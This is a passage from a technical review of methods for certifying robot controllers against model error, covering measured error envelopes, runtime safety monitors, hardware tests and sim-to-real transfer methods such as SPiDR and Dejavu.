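ForeReach first compares every pair of measurements. If two measured errors differ by more than L allows for the distance between them, plus 2σ, then L or σ must be wrong. If the data pass this test, each measurement limits the error at every other point z:

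error at z = measured error ± (σ + L · distance from z to the measurement).

The envelope at z is the overlap of these intervals. Suppose the corridor engineers measured errors of 1 cm at an offset of 0.1 m and 3 cm at 0.3 m, with no measurement error and the same limit of 0.2 cm per centimetre. At 0.2 m, the first measurement gives a range of −1 to 3 cm and the second gives 1 to 5 cm, so the error is between 1 and 3 cm. At 0.4 m, beyond both measurements, the overlap is 1 to 5 cm. If the second measurement had been 6 cm, the two measurements would have been inconsistent with the limit.

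ForeReach then propagates a reachable tube with this envelope. It withholds a certificate for any of three reasons and reports which one applies:

- The measurements contradict the supplied bounds.
- The tube leaves the certification domain, or the program cannot bound the model's curvature there.
- The tube comes too close to the unsafe set.

### Tests on two simulated machines

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on fixed plans for two simulated machines, using known equations to represent the machines' true behavior. Some plans stayed near the measurements, while others entered regions where no measurements had been taken.

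The first machine was a point mass moving in a plane, with 100 measurements. The researchers compared ForeReach with global calibration, which fits one error bound to all the data and applies it everywhere. Global calibration certified every plan that left the region covered by the data, but none of its tubes contained the machine's actual path, and half of those plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of them, because about 80% left the certification domain and the rest failed the obstacle check. Near the data, ForeReach certified 99.8% of the safe plans.

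The second machine was the six-variable vehicle, whose nominal model ignored the loss of tyre grip in hard turns. The measurements covered hard turns in one direction, and the unsupported plans turned hard in the other. With 400 measurements, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Tubes away from the data that contained the real path | Safe plans near the data that received a certificate |
|---|---|---|
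| ForeReach | 100% | 98% |
| Global calibration | 4% | 98% |
| Separate calibration for each region | 90% | 7% |
| Gaussian process, two standard deviations | 1% | 100% |
| Earlier method with a Lipschitz bound | 100% | 0% |

(A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a curve to data and attaches error bars to it.)

With more data, global calibration certified more of the safe plans near the data but became less safe away from it. As the number of measurements rose from 25 to 400, the share of safe plans it certified near the data rose from 7% to 98%. Away from the data, the share of its tubes that contained the real path fell from 42% to 4%. An engineer who tested only familiar plans would have seen only the improvement. The new measurements all came from the familiar region, so they narrowed the tube everywhere without adding any information about the other turns.

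ForeReach's 100% away from the data counts only the few plans that produced a complete tube, since about 95% left the domain first. The researchers also checked the supplied bound L against the equations that generated the "real" vehicle, which nobody can do for a physical one. The tests therefore show that a correct bound can give tubes narrow enough to be useful, but not how often engineers would have such a bound.

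### A false certificate

In another test, the researchers deliberately set too low a bound on how fast the error could change. The error was flat at all the measured speeds, so no pair of measurements contradicted the bound. At higher speeds the error rose steeply, and over the tested region it changed up to 31.7 times as fast as the bound allowed. ForeReach computed a tube that was too narrow and certified a plan that ran into the obstacle.

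Estimating the bound from the data would not have helped, because three methods that estimate it from the slopes between measurements all returned zero. The consistency test rejected the bound only after the researchers halved it again, and then in only 9 of 140 conditions. When they added measurement noise, the tube widened enough to fail the obstacle check, so ForeReach issued no certificate. The noise prevented the false certificate by accident, since the wrong bound still passed the consistency test.

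### Data can refute a model but not confirm it

Control theorists had discussed this asymmetry long before. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) concluded that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". To test whether a model with a given error set could have produced the data from an experiment, they look for a noise signal and a model error, both within their assumed limits, that together reproduce the measured output exactly. If no such pair exists, the model is wrong, but even if one does, the next experiment may still rule the model out.

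For the same reason, a bound fitted to past data tends to be too small. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, prove that the smallest error set able to explain a data set never shrinks as engineers add data. ForeReach's envelope does shrink with more data, but only because L stays fixed, whereas the smallest L that fits the measurements can grow but not shrink as data are added.

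A generous envelope reduces the risk, but the guarantee still assumes that the model error stays within it. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) proves that, for a class of linear systems, some parameter values outside the assumed set make the controlled machine unstable, however large the set is. Engineers can at least choose tests that are likely to expose a bad bound. In *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues argue for designing the validation experiment around the model's intended use. For a certificate, this means testing the states and inputs that the certified plan will need.

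### The controller changes the errors the machine meets

If engineers measure the error under one controller and use those measurements to design another, the new controller may take the machine to states and inputs where the error is larger than any they recorded.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a measured safety margin makes a safe machine unsafe. The machine's position x starts each run between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. For an input u, the model predicts a velocity of u, but the real velocity is −(1 + x) · u, so the machine moves in the opposite direction to the prediction.

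During calibration the input is always −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but the real machine's motor runs backwards, so x moves safely away from zero. Over runs of two seconds, the error in velocity stays below about 1.34 in 90% of cases. The engineers use this figure as the margin for model error in a barrier condition. The new controller commands inputs between 0.84 and 1.34 to push x away from zero. The error exceeds 2.5 from the start, almost twice the margin, and the motor drives the machine through the limit in every run.

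The example is extreme, and random inputs in both directions, like those Akella and colleagues used, would have exposed the fault. But a larger margin always changes the controller, which may then need a different margin.

To break this circle, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the margin in rounds. In each round they run the machine with the current controller and calibrate a threshold q from the errors. The next margin must satisfy

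next margin ≥ q + κ · |next margin − current margin|,

where κ limits how much the error can grow per unit of change in the margin. If the current margin is 10, the threshold is 4 and κ is 0.2, the next margin can drop to 5, because 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. The rule gives a probabilistic guarantee for the next controller before it runs.

The guarantee requires Lipschitz bounds on the unknown dynamics, the model and the controller. The basic formula gives a κ that grows exponentially with the length of a run, but the convergence proof requires κ to be below 1/3. Each round requires new runs on the machine, so engineers lose part of the advantage of certifying a controller without hardware trials.

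Other people and robots complicate matters further because they react to the machine. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a robot that changes its distance from pedestrians changes how they walk, which changes the distance it needs to keep. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a change like this, caused by the system's own controller, an endogenous distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses limits similar to κ for teams of robots whose margins affect one another.

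### Changes after the measurements

When a robot enters a new region, its old measurements are still correct but don't apply there. Changes in wear, payload and temperature can make the measurements wrong even at states the robot has visited many times. A 10 kg robot that picks up a 5 kg load accelerates a third less under the same force. Warming a motor's copper windings by 50 °C raises their resistance by about 20%, so the same voltage produces about a sixth less torque at standstill. Contact can abruptly change the equations of motion. If a robot arm touches a table one time step earlier than the model predicts, the error in that step may be far larger than any error in free motion.

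Engineers can calculate in advance how much change a certificate tolerates. The corridor robot's worst offset is five times the largest push, so it stays off the walls as long as every push is below 10 cm, or 2.5 times the measured 4 cm. If wear can increase the largest push by at most 0.5 cm a month, the robot needs new measurements within a year. But this limit on wear is another assumption about errors that nobody has measured yet. Data from similar robots can support it if this robot wears the same way.

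### Staying within the domain

The simplest response is to reject any plan whose tube leaves the certification domain, as ForeReach does. Srinivasan and colleagues describe planners with a "trusted domain" that apply the same idea while choosing a route. This approach assumes that the envelope holds throughout the domain and that the robot can do its job there. It also assumes that the state includes everything that matters, because the domain check cannot detect conditions that the state leaves out, such as worn tyres.

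### Monitoring the error and falling back

Engineers can also compare each new state with the model's prediction while the machine runs. A single error outside the envelope shows that the envelope is too small, unless sensor noise explains the error. Smith and Doyle proposed running their test continuously to detect faults. A slow rise in the smallest model error that could explain the data would suggest deterioration, and a sudden jump would suggest a failure.

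Statistical certificates need a different kind of monitor, because a single bad step may be due to chance. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a nonnegative function B of the state, which is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The certificate is the claim that B does not increase on average from one step to the next. If that is true, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B.

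Their monitor works like a gambler betting against this claim. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ · (change in B),

where it chooses the stake λ before it observes the change. If the certificate is correct, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run. In tests with a learned robot controller, the monitor and a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

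The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. Cao and colleagues note that a machine can move towards danger without triggering an alarm as long as its motion remains statistically consistent with the certificate. Evidence also takes time to build up. A score that grows by 10% per step needs 32 steps to reach 20, and the machine may crash before then.

After an alarm, the machine needs a safe action and enough room to carry it out. If the corridor robot is within its usual 0.2 m of the centre, the model predicts an offset of at most 0.16 m after the next step. A single unexpected push of less than 0.34 m would leave it short of the wall, and it could then stop. A drone cannot stop in the air by switching off its motors. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) therefore predicts the first moment when switching controllers would no longer bring the machine back into its safe tube,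 and uses it to limit how late the switch may happen.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. The action is allowed only if the predicted states under a backup controller stay safe and end in a set that the machine can remain in. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The proof assumes Lipschitz bounds on the dynamics and the backup, a calibrated error model, and predicted distributions with negligible skewness. The backup's guarantee therefore depends on an error model, and if the alarm went off because that model had failed, the guarantee may no longer hold. A fallback helps most when it needs much less knowledge of the machine than normal operation does.

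Engineers can adjust the envelope during the run instead of switching controllers. *Neural Barriers* (2026) lets the model error change over time, learns a correction online and adds a margin for the remaining error. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) recalibrates its error radius to account for changes in properties that the robot cannot observe directly. According to the paper, guaranteeing zero violations would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

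Some of these methods control only the long-run rate of missed errors. A 1% miss rate over 10,000 steps allows 100 misses, and all of them could come in a row while the robot crosses a patch of ice.

### Measuring where the plan goes

If a plan enters a region without data, engineers can take measurements there. Huang and colleagues tested this with a neural network that plans 20 inputs at a time for the simulated vehicle. With 400 measurements on a fixed grid, ForeReach certified 70% of the safe plans. With 400 in the regions the network's plans visit, it certified 97%. Placing 50 measurements this way worked as well as placing 400 on the grid.

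The corridor robot can reach the new region safely by exploring outwards in small steps, provided its error depends only on its offset and changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre of offset. From 0.30 m, where the error is at most 4 cm, it aims for 0.35 m and lands no further out than 0.39 m. There the error is at most 5.8 cm, so its normal steering brings it back to 0.37 m or less on the next step. The engineers then have a new measurement without having risked a collision. Without a limit on how fast the error changes, they could not guarantee that the first step into new territory was safe.

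*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) develops this kind of exploration for a single continuous run. In its drone example, the plans become less cautious as the drone learns and the uncertainty shrinks. But measurements taken along one plan support only that plan and similar ones, and they go out of date like any other data.

### Deriving the bound from physics

Physical equations can provide a limit on the error's slope that measurements cannot. For the simulated vehicle, Huang and colleagues used the formula for the loss of tyre grip to calculate how steeply the resulting error could change with speed and steering angle. They divided the operating range into 128 million cells and bounded the slope over each whole cell, so they could not miss a steep section between test points.

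Engineers rarely know the exact parameter values in such a formula, so the researchers also calculated bounds that hold for ranges of values. ForeReach certified 99% of the safe plans near the data with ranges of ±5% around the true values, and 87% with ranges of ±20%. Neither setting produced a false certificate away from the data.

These results assume that the formula has the right form and that the true parameters lie within their ranges. Engineers can test individual parts to support both assumptions without driving the whole vehicle into the dangerous region. But if a wheel bearing comes loose and adds a vibration that the formula leaves out, widening the parameter ranges may not cover it.

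## Tests on physical robots

ForeReach's tests used simulated machines, whose errors came from equations the researchers had written. A physical robot also has errors that nobody has modeled, so it is a harder test of whether a measured envelope contains the robot's errors. Several groups have measured envelopes on hardware, but they differ in what they then certified and how hard they tried to disprove it.

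### From measurements to finished controllers

Akella and colleagues went all the way from measuring the error to running a finished controller, both on the wheeled robots of the Robotarium and on a four-legged robot. The nominal model for both was the unicycle. For a forward speed v, a turning rate ω and a time step Δt, it predicts

x(next) = x + Δt · v · cos(heading)

y(next) = y + Δt · v · sin(heading)

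heading(next) = heading + Δt · ω.

| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 3.2 × 2 m | 5 × 5 m |
| Top speed | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Top turning rate | 3.14 rad/s | 0.3 rad/s |
| Model step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Measurements used for the envelope | 600 | 100 |
| One-step coverage, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Obstacles | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Hardware runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |

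The researchers measured 600 errors on the Robotarium, using random inputs at random positions, and set the envelope's radius to the largest error, 0.198. They then took 1,800 more measurements. The radius was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400, so at most 12 exceeded it. None of the first 600 could exceed it, because it was their maximum, so at most 0.67% of the new measurements did.

The figure of 0.198 combines metres and radians. A Robotarium robot can drive only 6.6 mm in one step, so most of the error was probably in the heading, where 0.198 radians is about 11 degrees. But the envelope is a ball, so it also allows a position error of 19.8 cm in every step. Errors of that size could move the robot from the centre of the arena over the nearest edge in six steps, or a fifth of a second, whatever the controller did, so no controller could be given a worst-case certificate against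 this envelope. A separate bound for each state variable would have avoided the problem.

Akella and colleagues instead drew the errors uniformly at random from the ball. Even these errors would be large under the printed formula, with a standard deviation in position of about 9 cm per step along each axis, far more than the robot can correct. A controller probably could not steer between ten obstacles under such errors, so the simulation may have scaled them differently.

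Each simulated test placed the start, goals and obstacles randomly on a grid, and the robot had to avoid collisions for 200 steps. If these are model steps, a Robotarium run lasted 6.6 seconds, long enough to drive 1.3 m, less than half the length of the arena. Akella and colleagues accepted a controller once the tests supported a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

That confidence applies to one candidate, and the researchers tried at least ten for each machine. The paper gives the number of tests per candidate as 500 in the text and 300 in a caption. A controller with a true success rate just below 99% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. Among ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. With 500 tests each, that chance falls to about 6%. The researchers then ran the finished controllers through 20,000 more simulated layouts,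 which confirmed the bound, so any remaining doubt concerns the hardware.

### What a run of successes can show

The formula for N samples also applies to hardware runs. The lowest success rate p that N independent successes leave plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/N).

For 40 successes this gives 92.8%, and for ten it gives 74.1%, both below the 99% from simulation. The paper doesn't say clearly whether these totals include the four illustrated runs per machine. If those runs are extra, the figures rise to 93.4% and 80.7%. Supporting 99% on hardware would take 299 successes in a row, or 473 runs with one failure.

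These are lower limits, and the real success rates may well be 99% or higher. But a robot that fails an average of once in 20 runs would still complete 40 in a row 13% of the time, and ten in a row 60% of the time. The hardware layouts came from the same random distribution as the simulated ones, so the calculation is reasonable for similar layouts in the same arena, but it doesn't extend to a different floor or a worn wheel.

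The 99% success rate is for a simulated robot with independent random errors, while the bound on the real robot's error covers only one step at a time. No theorem in the paper converts this rate into one for the hardware. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from the hardware runs, which support success rates of about 93% and 74%.

Akella and colleagues also report no hardware runs with a controller developed without the measured gap, so the successes do not show that using the gap made a difference. Sangeerth and Jagtap made this comparison in the Gazebo simulator. Their mecanum robot hit an obstacle when they designed the controller using the nominal model alone, and reached its target when the design allowed for the measured error.

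In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) defined the gap over a whole run. They score how well a robot carries out a task, for example by its smallest distance to an obstacle, and search for the test in which the average real and simulated scores differ most. Subtracting this difference from the worst average score in simulation gives a lower bound on the real robot's average score. If the simulated robot's worst average clearance is 30 cm and the largest difference is 12 cm, the real average is at least 18 cm. For a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, they found different gaps in different environments. Their procedure requires running the candidate gait on the hardware, but the later one-step method does not.

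### A model that fitted the data and destabilised the arm

Liu and colleagues computed worst-case bounds for a six-joint Schunk robot arm. The arm's software calculates the torques needed to cancel gravity and the coupling between joints, so that each joint ideally accelerates as commanded. The error sets cover the errors in this calculation.

The researchers recorded 33 minutes of random motions, with a reading every 4 milliseconds, and treated each reading as the start of a new test case. This gave 497,880 overlapping cases per joint. They then solved a single optimisation problem to find error sets that explained all the measurements and feedback gains that minimised the worst-case tracking error within the motors' limits. They ran the arm with the new gains and, if the new measurements fell outside the predicted sets, added them to the data and repeated the optimisation.

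They tried several nominal models. Some included the *observer*, the software that estimates joint velocity from position readings, and some included the communication delay. The results for the discrete-time models, with figures for the first joint, were as follows:

| Nominal model | Allowed acceleration error (rad/s²) | Chosen natural frequency (rad/s) | Predicted tracking error (position and velocity combined) | Outcome on the arm |
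|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 2.25 | 98 | 0.21 | Unstable |
| Motion and observer | 1.63 | 40 | 0.29 | Unstable |
| Motion and delay | 1.88 | 35 | 0.31 | Two joints needed a second round |
| Motion, observer and delay | 1.37 | 19 | 0.37 | Stayed inside the predicted sets |

The natural frequency describes how fast a joint corrects its errors. The simplest model predicted the smallest tracking error, and its error sets accounted for every test case, but the controller designed from it made the real arm unstable.

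The delay alone can explain this. Liu and colleagues assume a delay of one 4-millisecond cycle in each direction, or 8 milliseconds in total. By a standard phase calculation, an otherwise ideal joint becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 6.6 milliseconds with the gains from the first row, or about 34 milliseconds with those from the last row.

The original recordings used a hand-tuned controller with a natural frequency of 20, whose commands changed slowly enough that the delay caused only small errors. The faster controller changed its commands more abruptly, so the same delay caused larger errors. The envelope had covered the arm under the old controller but not under the new one. Liu and colleagues also point out that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the robot. Recording unstable motion in advance would have supplied the missing data, but it could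 have endangered the arm and its operator.

The most complete model passed its validation motion in the first round, which supports the predicted sets for one arm in ordinary movement. However, an inadequate model could be discovered only by running its controller on the arm, so the procedure loses some of the advantage of certifying without rollouts.

### Arms that strike a board

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* uses one set of equations for free motion and another for contact, in which the surface acts as a spring and damper. The error sets cover the motion, the sensor readings and the jump between the two sets of equations.

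The study used two three-joint arms, A with a reach of 76 cm and B with a reach of 104 cm. They struck a wooden board at vertical speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, five times at each speed. Each run lasted two seconds and produced 2,000 readings.

| Runs used to fit the model | Runs compared with its predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of A, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | A at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s | All inside |
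| The same ten | A at 0.25 m/s | Some readings outside |
| The same ten and one of A at 0.25 m/s | A at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s | All inside |
| The same ten and one of B at 0.2 m/s | A and B at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | B outside by less than 0.2 mm for 0.05 s, otherwise inside |

The model worked at speeds between the measured ones but failed at 0.25 m/s, 25% above the highest measured speed. At 0.25 m/s, the impact tilted the arm's mounting, an effect not seen in the slower runs. One extra run at this speed was enough to correct the predictions, but someone had to know to test it.

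The force ranges had to be wide to cover the data. During contact, the first model's range extended 154 N on either side of its central value, more than half of the study's example safety limit of 300 N. Including the fast impact raised this to 240 N. The range for vertical position extended only about 0.3 mm on either side, or 1.3 mm for the model that covered both arms. A separate fit that gave force more weight produced tighter force predictions and looser position predictions, so engineers can use one model for force limits and another for position limits.

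The ten runs contain 20 seconds of motion, and fitting the error sets took 4 to 13 minutes of computing. According to the study, conventional tests of contact tasks can take several hours, even after a minor change to the robot. But ten runs are too few for the scenario formulas to give any guarantee, because the contact part of the model alone has 14 adjustable set sizes. The evidence instead comes from the 15 runs at intermediate speeds, which repeat only three different motions.

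### Hardware tests from 2026

Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the predicted sets from *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* on a one-tenth-scale car. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position and heading. The researchers logged the data 20 times a second and resampled them to 10. They took 261 one-step measurements, about 26 seconds of driving, from three runs and tested on a fourth. The error sets combine a bounded part with a normally distributed random part, so engineers can choose the coverage.

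At targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, the sets contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the states in the test run. The last figure is below its target, although the paper describes the guarantee as met. This is weak evidence against the method. The percentages would fit a run of 56 steps with one miss at each of the two higher targets, and sets with exactly 99% coverage would miss at least once in 56 independent steps about 43% of the time. The more useful finding is that sets fitted to a single run were too optimistic and did not hold for other runs. Measurements from one run can share a condition, such as the battery's charge, that differs in the next. The test checked only predictions and did not certify a controller.

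In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural-network controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor in simulation. They did not measure the error envelope, but trained some of the controllers with assumed noise in the sensors and motors. They enlarged the region of starting states in stages, and at each stage required a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence, which takes 459 simulated runs without a failure. The final regions had 6 times the volume of a mathematically certified one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both increases correspond to stretching every axis by about 57%, and the volumes differ because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

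On the real cart-pole, the final controller trained with noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions. A linear controller with a mathematical proof took 19 to 20 seconds. When the researchers pointed a powerful fan at the quadrotor, the linear controller failed, while the final neural controllers completed the course. The linear controller's proof covered only the nominal model and ignored model error, so this result is not a failure of a worst-case certificate.

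Statistical verification in simulation did not guarantee transfer. A first-stage controller trained without noise passed its simulated tests but failed to stabilise the physical cart-pole, while the one trained with noise succeeded. Both first-stage controllers for the quadrotor passed in one simulator but failed in a more detailed one.

### Attempts to break the guarantee

The studies differ most in how they obtained the envelope and in whether they looked for conditions that would defeat it.

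| Machine | Source of the envelope | What the researchers certified | Attempt to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium and four-legged robot | Hardware | Controller, against random errors | Random layouts only |
| Six-joint arm | Hardware | Controller, against the worst case | None deliberate, but early designs failed |
| Arms striking a board | Hardware | Predicted sets only | Faster impacts and a second arm |
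| One-tenth-scale car | Hardware | Predicted sets only | One new run |
| Cart-pole and quadrotor | Assumed noise | Controller, by random simulation | Fan |
| Mecanum robot | Simulator | Controller, against the worst case | Run in the simulator |

Of these, only the work on the six-joint arm combined an envelope measured on hardware with a worst-case calculation for the controller. The contact study searched hardest for a condition outside the envelope and found one. The fan test was a general test of robustness, but nobody had established whether the fan's force lay within the errors that the verification allowed, so the outcome could not have confirmed or refuted the certificate.

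Hardware runs could provide much more evidence if researchers also checked whether every one-step error fell within the envelope. Forty runs of 200 steps contain 8,000 such errors. They are not independent, but they come from running the finished controller, and a single error outside the envelope would show that the guarantee's premise is false, even if the robot reached its goal.

Researchers could also reproduce the worst case. For the corridor robot, they could tilt the floor until the slope pushes the robot just under 4 cm sideways at every step. If the certificate is right, a robot that starts on the centre line should settle within 20 cm of it.

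## Certificates that use real-world trials or randomised simulators

A worst-case certificate requires an error envelope and a model that can be analysed in a proof. Many robot controllers are neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Their designers usually deal with model error in other ways. Some vary the simulator during training, and others run trials on the real machine and calculate what the results guarantee.

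### Training over many simulators

*Domain randomisation* trains one controller in many simulators. Each has its own values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, drawn at random from ranges that the designers choose. To include safety, they also define a *cost*, for example 1 for every step in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, with later steps counting slightly less. Training then looks for the controller with the highest average reward for which

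average cost over the simulators ≤ d,

where d is the budget.

The average failure rate across randomised simulators can be low even if the controller always fails in one of them. In the corridor with the post, about 5% of simulated runs end in a collision when each run has a steady push drawn at random from the envelope, so designers who accept that rate would pass the controller. But a real floor has only one slope, and if it pushes the robot 3.8 cm to the right, the robot hits the post in every sufficiently long run.

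Checking the worst simulator instead of the average would not be enough either, because reality may differ from all of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example in which a machine chooses once between two actions. In every simulator, action 1 leads to an unsafe state with probability 55% and action 2 with probability 50%. In reality the probabilities are 60% and 55%, and the safety limit is 55%. The unsafe state also brings the reward, so training picks action 1, which is within the limit in every simulator but over it in reality. The same construction works however small the difference between the simulators and reality.

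Randomising over wider ranges does not always help. In a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the trained controllers still broke the safety limit in the test simulator. A wide range can also include environments that need opposite actions. For example, a robot on the centre line should steer right if the floor pushes it left, and left if the floor pushes it right. Han and Feng (2026) prove in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that a controller that sees only the present state must do badly in at least one of two such environments, however much it trains. Their controller uses recent experience to estimate which environment it is in.

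### Optimising against a set of transition laws

A *Markov decision process* describes a machine by its *transition law*, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single law by a set P of laws. With a safety budget, the problem is to maximise

the lowest expected reward over all laws in P,

subject to

the highest expected cost over all laws in P ≤ d.

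If the real law is in P, the real expected cost is within the budget. This is the error-envelope argument in probabilistic form. The constraint is exactly a worst-case certificate if P contains every law that keeps the next state within the envelope, the cost counts collisions, and the budget is zero. With a positive budget, the guarantee limits only the expected cost.

These problems are hard to solve, partly because the law that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the highest cost. As and colleagues describe algorithms with proofs of safety but say that such methods usually require large changes to existing training software. They also describe versions that scale to larger problems, though some of these versions lack formal guarantees.

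### Penalising disagreement among simulators

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation and adds a penalty where the simulators disagree. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · average distance.

The distance measures how far apart the distributions of simulated and real next states are, averaged over the states and actions the controller encounters in simulation. L limits how fast the expected future cost can change with the state. The discount factor γ sets how much later costs count. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so even small one-step errors can use up the budget.

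If the designers add a penalty at least as large as the second term to the cost during training, any controller that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality. But nobody can calculate that term without data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore sends the same state and action to several simulators and uses

cost + λ · (variance of the predicted next states).

A separate theorem relates this variance to the real distance, assuming that reality lies close to the mixture of simulators. The theorem includes an error term that does not shrink as the designers add simulators. The assumption matters because the simulators can all share the same error. If they all leave out the same slippery patch, their predictions there match and the penalty does not reflect the error.

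As and colleagues tested each controller in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. On the Go1, a step had a cost of 1 if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget on both machines, while ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. An earlier robust method followed the commands in only 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, possibly because it trained in a single simulator.

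These results depended on the weight λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it during trials on the real machine until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first trial is safe if the starting value is large enough, but judging whether it is depends on prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy.

### Testing a new controller on the old one's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026) present a method, Dejavu, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that needs no assumption about the simulator's accuracy. It applies when a safe controller, the *incumbent*, is already running on the real machine and engineers want to replace it with a candidate trained in simulation. Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost on that machine from the incumbent's runs.

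It does so with *importance weights*. Suppose the incumbent passes an obstacle on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20%. It collides on 1% of left passes and 5% of right ones. The candidate would choose each side half the time. Each recorded left pass gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each right pass 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted collision rate is

0.8 × 1% × 0.625 + 0.2 × 5% × 2.5 = 3%,

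exactly the candidate's own rate, although the candidate has never moved the machine. Over a longer run, the weights of the individual actions multiply. Ten actions with weight 2.5 give a total of about 9,500, so a single run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore keeps each candidate close to the incumbent during training and caps the total weight at about 2.7.

The engineers then bet against the claim that the candidate's cost is at the limit, much as the runtime monitor of Cao and colleagues bets against a barrier certificate. After each run they multiply their capital, initially 1, by

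1 + stake · (limit − weighted cost),

with both costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The engineers can check after every batch of runs and deploy the candidate as soon as the capital gets there.

Dejavu covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing a total error probability of 7.5% among all future tests. In the first test, the capital must reach about 53. Another 2.5% allows for the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe, so the probability that any controller ever deployed exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%.

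This calculation does not use the simulator, which affects only how good the candidates are and therefore how much data they need. When the weighted costs have a large scatter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as 1/s², where s is the distance between the candidate's cost and the limit. If the limit is 5, a candidate with a cost of 4 needs about four times as many runs as one with a cost of 3 and the same scatter. An optimistic simulator produces candidates with costs close to or above the limit. Except with the small error probability, those above the limit fail the test and the incumbent stays in place.

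### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, using a second simulator in place of the real machine. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic and repeated each experiment 20 times.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run as fast as possible | Reach a goal | Cross a 4 × 4 grid |
| A step costs 1 for | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | Entering a hazard | Standing on ice |
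| Limit on expected cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main change from the training simulator | Motors 10–30% stronger | Motors 10–30% stronger, one-step delay | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| Mean "real" steps used | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Average weight after the cap | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its guaranteed error rate on all three and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly on the "real" machine earned the most but often deployed unsafe controllers. An older method that also tests candidates on the incumbent's data was safe but barely improved. SPiDR was also safe and used no "real" data in the reported runs, but Tangri and Calliess had first tuned its penalty weight in trials on the "real" machine, which the data count excludes.

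The 20 repetitions are too few to confirm the 10% figure. Even 20 without an unsafe deployment would show only that the rate is below 14%, at 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the weights never reach the cap. Uncapped weights average exactly 1, so the last row of the table shows that this assumption failed. Capping makes a candidate look safer than it is. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step, the paper's formula would allow the running task's cost to be underestimated by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual bias was probably far smaller, since the deployed controllers were safe in separate test runs, but that evidence comes from the runs rather than the theorem.

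### The need for an incumbent

Dejavu needs data from an existing controller, and a new robot has no such controller. The robot's first controller needs either its own safety proof or a series of test runs on the hardware. Tangri and Calliess used 256 test runs for the two larger tasks. The envelope method needs only a simple controller to take the measurements.

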